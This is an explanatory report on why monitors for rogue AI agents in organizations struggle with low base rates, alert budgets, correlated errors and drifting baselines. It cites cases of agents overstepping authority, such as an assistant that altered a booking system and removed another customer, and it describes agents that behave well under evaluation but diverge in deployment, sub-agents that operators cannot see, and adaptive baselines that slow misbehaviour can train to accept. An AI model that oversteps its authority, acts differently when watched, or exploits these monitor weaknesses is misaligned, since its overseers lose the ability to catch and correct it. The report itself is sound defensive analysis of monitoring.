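# Base rates and drifting baselines in monitoring for rogue AI agents inside organizations

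## Background: intrusion detection and AI agents at work

Intrusion detection is the practice of recording activity on an organization's computers and searching the records for breaches of its rules. The field dates from about 1980. For most of its history, the recorded events came from people or from malicious programs that people had written. A growing share now comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves through tools such as a command line, a browser or company software. A company that runs many agents can accumulate millions of recorded agent actions, nearly all of them ordinary work. Its security team has to find the few that came from a rogue agent, one that acts outside what its operators authorized.

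In this report, a "rogue" agent is one that exceeds its authority, whatever its motive. It may be over-eager to finish, wrongly believe it has permission, or have some aim of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide from six cyber security agencies in five countries, uses "rogue agents" mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised. The broader sense better fits the older field of intrusion detection. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an incident as any violation, or imminent threat of violation, of an organization's security policies, acceptable-use policies or standard security practices. That definition covers authorized users who misuse their privileges, as well as a user who mistypes an address and, without malice,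 tries to connect to the wrong system.

Nobody can read all these records by hand. Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Even a site that small could produce about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging something a user or program did. Software therefore has to sort the records first and pass on only alarms. The number of alarms that staff can investigate in a given time is the *alert budget*, which is small for a lone part-time officer.

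### Flagging the unusual and flagging the known

Early researchers settled on two strategies. *Anomaly detection* treats anything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. The first such systems were self-learning, meaning that they observed a user or computer for a while and learned what it normally did. In *signature detection*, someone decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable and writes a pattern that identifies it, and the system raises an alarm whenever the pattern appears.

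Suppose an agent has spent three months editing a website's code and then opens the payroll database. An anomaly detector can flag this even if nobody wrote a rule about payroll, because the agent has not done it before. A signature detector will flag it only if someone has put the payroll database on a list. But a signature for "switches off logging" works on an agent's first day, when an anomaly detector has no history to compare with.

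Axelsson compares the strengths and weaknesses of the two strategies. Anomaly detection should catch attacks that are new to the system, as well as abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to define in a policy. It requires considerable processing, and a patient attacker can gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Signature detection should catch known attacks and clear-cut violations quickly and with little processing, but it has trouble detecting previously unknown attacks, and its signature database needs frequent updates. Researchers were already proposing to combine the two in 1988. The Australian Signals Directorate includes both approaches in its advice for agents, which is to look for unusual patterns with "rules or behavioural baselines".

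In theory, anomaly detection is the better match for rogue agents, because an agent with wide permissions can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to forbid. The Directorate's guide gives the example of an agent assigned to maximize a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. A rule against disabling updates is easy to write, but someone has to think of it beforehand. But unusual behaviour is good evidence of trouble only where normal behaviour is fairly narrow and stable, and the behaviour of agents at work may be neither.

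### Terms for measuring a detector

The *detection rate* is the share of rogue events that set off an alarm. If testers stage ten unauthorized deletions and eight set off an alarm, the detection rate is 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. If 20 of 1,000 ordinary agent runs set off an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 2%. Testers can estimate both rates before deployment by running the detector on events they already know to be rogue or harmless.

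To decide whether an alarm is worth an hour's work, an analyst needs to know the detector's *precision*, the share of alarms that are rogue events, which neither figure gives. If five out of 50 alarms turn out to be rogue events, the precision is 10%. Axelsson calls precision the Bayesian detection rate. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which Axelsson defines as the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. Yet even Axelsson's paper refers in places to a 50% false alarm rate where this can only mean that half of the alarms are false.

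Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all monitored events that are rogue, whether or not they trigger an alarm. Three rogue runs among 30,000 make a base rate of one in 10,000. Axelsson's calculation shows that when rogue events are this rare, a detector with excellent test results can still produce mostly false alarms. An organization seldom knows its base rate, because it has to find rogue events before it can count them. The base rate also changes with the unit counted. A single agent run may contain several hundred actions, only one of them out of bounds, so the same week of work has a far lower base rate when counted by action than by run.

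In anomaly detection, a *baseline* is the detector's stored description of normal behaviour, for instance that a certain agent edits three code repositories, always on weekdays. *Drift* is change over time in legitimate behaviour that makes the baseline out of date. If the team assigns that agent some weekend server maintenance, its work on the first Saturday will set off alarms although nothing is wrong. Updating the baseline stops the alarms, but a baseline that updates itself too readily can come to include misbehaviour.

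### What an agent leaves on record

A *trajectory* is the full record of one agent run, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. If a developer asks an agent to repair a failing software test, the trajectory starts with that request and any standing instructions from the company. It then records the model's reasoning about likely causes, the command that runs the test, and the output. Further reasoning, file edits and test runs are added until the agent reports back. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring all of this, including user prompts, tool calls, reasoning, memory use and the agent's actions. A *monitor* is a program that reads trajectories or logs and raises alarms. It is often a language model too, like the one OpenAI uses to monitor its own internal agents.

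Employers have nothing comparable for their human staff. A server log may show that an employee opened a file, but not what the employee was thinking. An agent's written reasoning sometimes provides that information, and the Directorate suggests looking for mismatches between what an agent says it intends and what it then does. But agents' records are bulky, often repetitive and loosely structured, and a tool may do part of its work where the monitor can't see it.

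### Why agents resemble insiders

Apart from leaving a richer record, an agent looks to a security team much like an employee. It starts with valid credentials, whereas an outside attacker has to get in, which may leave traces. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of agents on company laptops, that a coding agent acts with the rights of the user who runs it and edits files, installs packages, runs tests and opens encrypted connections just as a developer does. It is normal for a program on a developer's machine to hold a connection to a remote service and run commands.

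Valid credentials also make the logs misleading. In one of the Directorate's fictional scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions run under an identity the company trusts.

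An AI agent can become an insider threat without any attacker being involved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent because of goals it picked up in training. The survey compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals. According to the survey, no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment. The survey's conclusion doesn't indicate how many real agents fit that description, but it is a reason for anyone worried about them to monitor agents at work as well as test them beforehand.

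The comparison with employees is weaker for habits. A payroll clerk does payroll work most days, and a baseline captures that regularity. A general-purpose agent may write database queries in the morning and summarize contracts in the afternoon. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Directorate notes, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context changes. So an agent can behave in a way it never has before while doing exactly what someone asked.

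### Three kinds of rogue activity

#### An approved agent that exceeds its task

Here the organization knows about the agent, usually has its trajectory, and must judge whether a particular action fell within the job. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from outside the workplace. A user in Australia had an AI assistant book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. It did what the user wanted, but by means the user had not explicitly approved, and it could not undo the removal. The request itself was not suspicious, so a monitor that looked only at the request would have had no reason to raise an alarm.

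#### An agent that an employee runs without approval

The agent may do flawless work and stay within everything its user asked, but the organization has not consented to its use. In Canale and Soulis's account, the person responsible is typically a well-meaning employee who wants to get more done, does not try to hide the agent and often does not know that a policy exists. Some employees write their own agents, which can be scripts of a few dozen lines with no installer or product name.

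The difficulty for a monitor is *coverage*, the share of agent activity that reaches it. A monitor that reads the trajectories of a company's approved coding agents will miss a home-made script on one analyst's laptop, however good the monitor is. Unapproved use of AI is common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that break their organization's policies, although that figure covers AI tools of all sorts, not just agents. *Unauthorized internal deployment* is the term for cases where agents run on an organization's own models or machines without the knowledge or approval of those responsible. It applies to AI developers as much as to anyone else.

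#### Agents that other agents start

An agent with a large task may split it up and start other agents to handle the parts. This is normal and mostly harmless, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may start sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation "in ways that are not always visible to operators". A person approved the original agent, but perhaps nobody approved its sub-agents, and it may be unclear whose limits apply to them. If a restriction in the original instructions gets lost along the chain, the sub-agents can also cause trouble without breaking any rule they received.

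Canale and Soulis extend this idea. Agents leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved, and some of these call a language model themselves, so they could create more without human involvement. Canale and Soulis call this mechanism plausible but unmeasured, and they know of no data on how fast it happens. For now, it is better to treat it as a possibility to watch for than as an established source of rogue activity.

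### How much of the traffic is now legitimate

Security teams have to find all three kinds among approved agent work, which has grown very quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Quantity is still the relevant measure for a security team, because a monitor has to process every change, whether or not it is useful.

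Public software projects show the same rise. Amplifying (2026), a tracker of coding agents, counted 1.9 million public pull requests (proposed code changes) with Claude Code's marker in one week of late November 2026, up from 7,700 a week in September 2025. The true number is higher, since one common way of merging changes removes the marker.

Growth on this scale affects both baselines and base rates. A baseline from 2024 would describe a company in which people typed most of the code, and almost everything its agents do today would look abnormal against it. The effect on the base rate is harder to predict. Axelsson expected audit data to grow faster than intrusions, which would make intrusions an even smaller share of the data. Rogue agent runs may instead increase in proportion to harmless ones, because both come from the same pool. The base rate would then stay the same, but a detector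 with an unchanged false-alarm rate would raise many times more false alarms. The alert budget would grow only if the organization found more investigators or better tools.

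## Probability: how rarity limits what an alarm can tell you

Suppose a medical test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson uses this example to introduce the *base-rate fallacy*, which is interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition is.

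Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. For a detector, it reads:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The numerator is the share of all events that are rogue and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and set one off. When rogue events are rare, 1 − base rate is close to 1, so the harmless share is about equal to the false-alarm rate and will far exceed the rogue share unless that rate is tiny.

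### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson's worked example is a small site that generates 1,000,000 audit records a day. It has two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is 66%. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers precision to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

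This example does not produce a large number of alarms each day. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so the stricter false-alarm rate produces one false alarm a day and the looser one about 100. A security officer could perhaps check 100 alarms a day, at most two of them real, but Axelsson fears that the officer would soon stop taking any of them seriously.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version of the argument, called the required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 "perhaps unattainably low". The 2000 paper compares this requirement with three published studies of detectors, using the most favourable figure wherever a study gave a range. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, which would put their precision between 15% and 0.15%. This group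 included the only anomaly detectors for which Axelsson found well-founded results. Three systems came close to the requirement. Two learned patterns in programs' calls to the operating system, and the third was the best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But Axelsson suspected that the DARPA test had varied the attacks and left the background traffic much the same, so the detectors never faced unfamiliar harmless behaviour.

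Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate is a guess, that the model treats all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and that the choice of ten records as the unit is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relies on studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills. He also concedes that proving detectors *cannot* meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they can. These caveats affect the numbers but not the formula, which holds for any detector and any base rate.

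### A hypothetical fleet of agents

In an invented example, a company's agents complete 10 million runs a month, and 10 of them are rogue. The base rate at a real company could be much higher or lower. The company's monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent in most tests. Each month it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is 0.09%, or one rogue run in every 1,112 alarms. At ten minutes an alarm, the reviews would take nearly 1,700 hours, a month's work for about ten people.

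For half of its alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only 9 false alarms in 10 million runs, about 1,100 times fewer than it does now.

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times as likely a signal is in a rogue event as in a harmless one. For an alarm, it is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Multiplying the odds before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. The company starts with odds of 1 to about a million that a given run is rogue. Its monitor's likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 1,100. Reaching even odds would require a likelihood ratio of about a million.

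Halving the monitor's false-alarm rate would double its likelihood ratio, while raising its detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the ratio by only a ninth. A signal that misses more rogue runs may therefore be more informative if it also produces far fewer false alarms. For example, a signal that appears in half of rogue runs but only one in 10 million harmless runs has a likelihood ratio of 5 million. In a typical month, it would produce five true alarms and one false one.

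Published tests of agent detectors seldom use base rates anywhere near this low. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then tested their own detectors on agents hijacked through planted instructions. One detector scored a randomly chosen hijacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

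A similar gap appears in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns agents that fail at their tasks, a much more common problem than agents going rogue. Failures made up 87% of the test runs, and measured precision was 97% to 99%. The paper calculates that the precision of a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would drop to 25% if one run in 20 failed, and to 6% if one in 100 did.

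A test and a workplace can differ in their mix of harmless runs as well as in their base rates. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 39% of the harmless runs they call hard negatives, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless runs. At the same 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on what the organization's legitimate agents are doing as well as on the detector. It will change as their work changes, which links this problem to drifting baselines.

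### What happens as the fleet grows

Suppose the company's agent traffic grows tenfold. Either the number of rogue runs stays at 10, perhaps because they all come from one badly configured project, or it grows to 100, because every run has the same small risk of going rogue. For the table, suppose also that the company can investigate 1,000 alarms a month and picks them at random.

| | Today | Only harmless runs grow | Both grow |
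|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a month | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Rogue runs | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| True alarms | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| Rogue runs found, on average | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

In the first kind of growth, precision falls by a factor of ten. In the second, precision stays the same, but the company still finds fewer than one rogue run a month, although there are now 100 to find. It would need ten times as many investigators to investigate the same share of alarms as before.

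Axelsson expected intrusions to be of the first kind. Agents that overstep out of eagerness or a mistaken belief probably fit the second kind better, and in that case a company that tracks only the precision of its alarms would miss the deterioration.

### When low precision is acceptable

Reviewing every alarm can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false, because each review takes a few minutes and a missed rogue agent might cost millions. At $50 a review, the hypothetical company would spend about $500,000 a month on its 10,009 alarms, or $55,600 for each rogue run found. If finding one prevents an average loss of $1 million, the reviews would be worth the money.

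This makes economic sense. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of ways to show that herds are free of an infection, describe the same trade-off in programmes that test cattle for disease. The best programme minimizes the cost of testing plus the expected cost of errors, so it accepts some errors that would cost more to prevent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a version for agent monitors. It multiplies the detection rate by the benefit of a detection, then subtracts the cost of running the monitor and the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm. For rare events, the benefit has to be weighted by how often rogue runs occur, and the false-alarm cost by how often harmless runs occur. Otherwise the formula treats the two kinds of run as equally likely and greatly understates the cost of false alarms.

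Whether an organization can tolerate low precision also depends on what happens after an alarm. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* says that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. The monitoring can also stop a conversation. If the hypothetical company's monitor halted every run it flagged, it would interrupt 10,000 legitimate runs a month to stop nine rogue ones.

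Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this difference in an experiment where one agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, and another agent keeps asking for it. The monitor is a small classifier that reads the first agent's internal activations each time it is about to write something. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model, the monitor caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret. Of the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks, which may be good enough if a flag only sends the call to a reviewer. But if any flag halted the agent, 59% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked the secret would have ended early.

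The other limit is the alert budget. A company that can review only 1,000 alarms a month has to choose which ones to drop, and reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first may not help much. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined mainstream monitors and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of their alarms were for safe runs. It also found that true and false alarms often received similar scores, so ranking them by score left them mixed together.

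*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold according to how many alarms a team can handle. A stricter threshold produces fewer alarms but misses more events. When Raghav tightened the threshold until only about one in 20 harmless episodes contained a flag, the share of harmless calls flagged fell from 5.5% to 0.1%, and the share of leaking calls caught fell from 82% to 21%. An alarm at the strict threshold is much stronger evidence of a leak, with a likelihood ratio of around 200 instead of 15. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Raghav chose the strict threshold using the test episodes themselves.

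### Adding a second check

A more promising approach is to check the alarms again before anyone sees them. Suppose the company adds a second stage that passes 90% of true alarms and only 1% of false ones. About 8 of the 9 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 0.09% to about 7.5%, and the combined detection rate would be 81%. A team can investigate 108 alarms a month. A third stage of the same quality would leave about seven true alarms and one false one.

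This works only if the stages make independent errors. The second stage's 1% false-alarm rate has to hold for the harmless runs that the first stage flagged, which are not typical harmless runs. Perhaps most of them involve legitimate maintenance work that looks destructive. If the second monitor is also prone to flagging such work, it might flag half of them, leaving 5,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.16%.

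Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a two-stage arrangement on a different task, grading text against a rubric. The first stage was Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text. Where Jev was wrong and most confident, 96% of the verdicts from ordinary language models matched its answer, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

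In a small test of agent monitoring, adding a second detector also did not help. Raghav required two detectors to agree before halting an agent, pairing the activation classifier with a check that read the same input as text. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the classifier alone caught 10 at a comparable rate of interruptions. Raghav suggests escalating to a reviewer with different information, such as a person, or a check on the drafted reply before it takes effect. If a company's monitor reads agents' reasoning, a useful second stage might look up whether anyone had authorized the action. The company should measure any second stage's error rates on alarms from the first stage, because using rates measured on ordinary traffic assumes that the two stages' errors are independent, which is in doubt.

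### Waiting for repeated alarms

An organization could also wait for the same agent to set off the monitor again. With the hypothetical monitor, two independent alarms about a persistently rogue agent have a combined likelihood ratio of 900 × 900, or 810,000. This raises odds of one to a million to nearly even.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long to wait before acting on a detector's signals in the older setting of human users, a few of whom are hackers. Most signals are false, so acting on every one is wasteful, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper derives the best waiting time mathematically, but finds the exact solution hard to apply in many situations, so it also develops a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule beat some commonly used policies, including acting after a fixed number of alarms.

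Repeated alarms, too, may not be independent. If an agent's legitimate job involves deleting old files, it may set off the same false alarm every night, and the tenth alarm adds hardly any evidence to the first. In Raghav's experiment, 69% of the harmless episodes would have contained at least one flag if calls had been flagged independently. The actual figure was 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes. Waiting for more alarms also gives a rogue agent time to finish. An agent can delete a database in its first and only run, whereas a person misusing an account may return over several weeks.

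### Counting runs instead of actions

If each run in the hypothetical fleet has 100 actions, and each rogue run has only one rogue action, the base rate is one in 100 million for actions and one in a million for runs. Counting runs instead of actions seems to make the problem a hundred times easier.

Most of that gain is illusory, because a longer unit also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If a monitor makes *n* independent checks on each harmless unit, each with probability *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. If the checks aren't independent, the rate for the whole unit can lie anywhere between 5% and the sum of the individual rates. An organization therefore can't predict from a false-alarm rate measured on single actions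 how many of its runs, or its employees' tasks, the monitor will interrupt.

Larger units help when a rogue agent leaves several pieces of evidence and a harmless one leaves few. One odd login is weak evidence, but an odd login followed by a large download and a deleted log may be strong evidence. Axelsson acknowledges that someone using a stolen account might affect far more than ten records, which would make the example's assumptions less suitable for detectors that look for impostors. Clustering alarms also helps, though less. If 10,000 false alarms come from 50 agents with unusual jobs, 50 conversations with the agents' owners might explain nearly all the alarms.

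### What it means when there are no alarms

Axelsson notes that an event without an alarm is almost certainly harmless. With a base rate of 2 harmful events in 100,000, this is true even if the detector is switched off, so it is little evidence that the detector works.

If nobody has seen an event in *n* tries, we can still estimate how common it could be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) explains the standard method, using the example of surgeons who report operations without complications. If the true risk is *r*, the chance of seeing no complication in *n* independent operations is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*. A surgeon with 100 complication-free operations can therefore be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%.

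One text classifier in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 3/825, or nearly 0.4%. At that rate, the hypothetical fleet would produce over 36,000 false alarms a month. To be 95% confident that a monitor raises no more than 9 false alarms per 10 million harmless runs, a tester would need about 3.3 million independent harmless runs without a single alarm. Even a 5% false-alarm rate takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify, as Gao shows. One of Gao's test sets had only 23 available for setting a threshold, which was too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the procedure set none. A monitor with no threshold raises no false alarms, but Gao rightly doesn't count that as a success.

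Treating the 3/*n* bound as the actual rate can mislead in the other direction. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a co-author's newborn daughter, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Roughly one baby in 250,000 has the disorder. The chance that she had it was 1.8% using the bound as the false-alarm rate, 100% using the observed rate of zero, and 5.3% when Winkler and colleagues combined the data with expert judgement about the test. An analyst facing the first alarm from a new monitor has the same problem, and should interpret it using a best estimate of the false-alarm rate.

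Once the monitor is in use, the organization wants a limit on the number of rogue runs the monitor has missed. The bound on the rate of rogue runs has to allow for imperfect detection, so it becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × detection rate). Animal-health authorities make the same correction. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* (2026), from the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health service, APHIS, calculates that 33 animals must test negative on a test with 86% sensitivity before inspectors can rule out infection in a tenth of a large herd. For 10 million agent runs and a detection rate of 90%, the bound is about 3 rogue runs in total. If the monitor catches only 10% of the rogue runs that matter, perhaps because those agents hide their activity, the bound rises to 30. Because *n* includes only the runs that reached the monitor, the bound doesn't cover agents that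 nobody connected to the monitor.

"No alarms" also has to mean no *confirmed* alarms. The hypothetical monitor should raise about 10,000 false alarms a month, so a month with no alarms at all would mean that it had broken. The company can't infer much from the total either. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a parasitic disease, models the number of positive tests as the expected true positives plus the expected false ones, with random variation around the sum. With 10,000 false alarms, that variation is around 100 in either direction, so nine true alarms wouldn't be noticeable in the total.

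So someone has to investigate the alarms, and each one left uninvestigated lowers the effective detection rate. If the company investigates 1,000 of its 10,009 alarms at random, that rate falls from 90% to about 9%, and the company has a 39% chance of finding none of its 10 rogue runs. If it finds none, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that its agents went rogue no more than about 33 times that month, even if its investigators make no mistakes.

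## Drift: what happens when normal behaviour keeps changing

The calculations above used fixed false-alarm rates. In practice, testers measure the rate on a sample of harmless work, and it holds only while harmless work still resembles that sample. Drift can therefore make a detector unreliable even if it passed all its tests and no agent ever goes rogue.

### A new mix of work, or new rules

Suppose a company's agents do coding in 90% of their runs and database maintenance in the other 10%. If the company moves half of all runs to maintenance, the mix of legitimate activity changes, but the rules stay the same. If it instead starts letting coding agents delete old backups, deletions that used to be violations become routine.

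*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this using the joint probability of a behaviour *x* and a label *y* (normal or abnormal), P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*). It calls a change in P(*x*), how often each behaviour occurs, a *virtual shift*, and a change in P(*y*|*x*), the chance that a given behaviour is normal, an *actual shift*.

Virtual shift can reduce a detector's performance, because real detectors are more accurate on some kinds of work than on others. Abbasi and colleagues' detector, for example, raised false alarms about three times as often on hard runs as on ordinary ones. If hard runs grew from 10% to 50% of its harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate would rise from 14.7% to 25.5% without any change in the rules. Han and colleagues concentrate on actual shift because they say virtual shift does not reduce performance, which would be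 true of a detector that was equally accurate on every kind of work.

A detector can learn a new mix of work from the traffic itself. But when the rules change, someone has to update the detector, because an authorized deletion may look exactly like an unauthorized one.

### Why a small shift causes many false alarms

Suppose a monitor gives every run a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless runs follow a normal distribution. The monitor raises an alarm at four standard deviations above their mean. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(4), or about 3 in 100,000 harmless runs, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

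If the agents' work changes and the mean harmless score rises by one standard deviation, the threshold will be only three standard deviations above the new mean. The false-alarm rate would then be 1 − Φ(3), or about 1.35 in 1,000, which is about 43 times higher than before. In the hypothetical fleet with 10 million runs a month, false alarms would rise from about 320 to 13,500 a month.

Drift increases false alarms by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The same shift multiplies them by 7 if the threshold is at two standard deviations, and by 110 if it is at five. The two limits on monitoring therefore make each other worse, because rare events call for a strict threshold. A wider spread of scores has a similar effect. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by a quarter, a threshold at four of the original standard deviations produces about 22 times as many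 false alarms.

A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of rogue runs, and then an update lowers every score by one standard deviation. False alarms almost disappear, but the detection rate drops to 61% if rogue scores have the same spread as harmless ones.

### Stale or absorbing

The obvious response is to let the baseline follow the behaviour. One common way is an exponentially weighted average, which moves the baseline a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new observation:

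new baseline = (1 − α) × old baseline + α × today's value

In this example, an agent reads 100 customer records a day, and an alarm goes off whenever the day's count is more than 50 above the baseline. The company might legitimately double the agent's workload to 200 records a day, or the agent might, without authorization, read four more records each day than the day before. The table compares how different baselines perform in each case.

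| Baseline | Legitimate doubling | Unauthorized rise of four records a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | False alarms every day | Alarm on day 13 |
| Slow average (α = 0.02) | False alarms for 35 days | Alarm on day 15 |
| Fast average (α = 0.1) | False alarms for 7 days | No alarm, ever |
| Fast average that skips days with alarms | False alarms every day | No alarm, ever |

The fast average misses the slow rise because the baseline climbs too. The gap between the agent's count and the baseline grows until both are rising by four a day, then levels off at 4/α, or 40 records, which is below the limit of 50. After 250 days the agent is reading 1,100 records a day, and the monitor still classifies this as normal.

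In this example, skipping days with alarms produces both failures. The slow rise still enters the baseline because it never sets off an alarm, while the legitimate doubling does set off alarms and so is never included.

Lane and Brodley (1998), in *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, studied this dilemma in human users. They collected the Unix commands of eight users over more than a year and built a profile of each user from an initial 1,000 tokens (command names and options). To simulate an intruder, they added 1,000 tokens of one user's commands to the end of another's. They then compared fixed profiles with adaptive ones. The adaptive profiles added new behaviour when the user seemed to be drifting away from the profile, but only if the detector had already classified that behaviour as normal.

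After 15,000 tokens, the adaptive profile for one user accepted 96.5% of that user's own behaviour, compared with 83% for the fixed profile. But the adaptive profile's detection rate against three other users had fallen from about 95% to between 26% and 53%, while the fixed profile still detected at least 95%. Lane and Brodley's explanation is that once some hostile behaviour had entered the adaptive profile, more could easily follow.

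For another user, the adaptive profile failed in the opposite way, accepting only 58% of its owner's behaviour, while the fixed profile accepted 81%. This user had apparently changed in ways that the adaptive profile didn't cover, so none of the new behaviour was added and the profile narrowed around the old habits. Across all users, this adaptive method matched or beat the fixed profile in 52% of tests of recognizing the owner, but did worse in nearly 85% of tests of detecting someone else.

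The "intruders" were other people doing their own work, which makes the test demanding but probably fair for rogue agents, since most of what they do will also look like work. Later methods didn't necessarily solve the problem. Sen (2014), in *Using instance-weighted naive Bayes for adapting concept drift in masquerade detection*, objects that self-updating user profiles rely on the detector's accuracy and fail to account for malicious records that enter the update by mistake.

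### How much drift costs real detectors

Researchers often shuffle a dataset before dividing it into training and test data. The detector then trains on some examples newer than those it is tested on, which hides any drift. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) measured this effect on detectors of malicious Android apps, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. On shuffled data, two published detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83, where F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. When the same detectors trained on apps from 2014 and were tested on apps from the next two years, their scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

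Those detectors are old, but the problem has persisted. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which covers 259,230 apps over five years, still found that detectors needed regular retraining and re-tuning. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors of the machine-generated domain names that malware uses. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but deteriorated rapidly within a year or two. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark spanning 12 years of Android apps, reports that long-term change is also difficult for methods designed to adapt to it.

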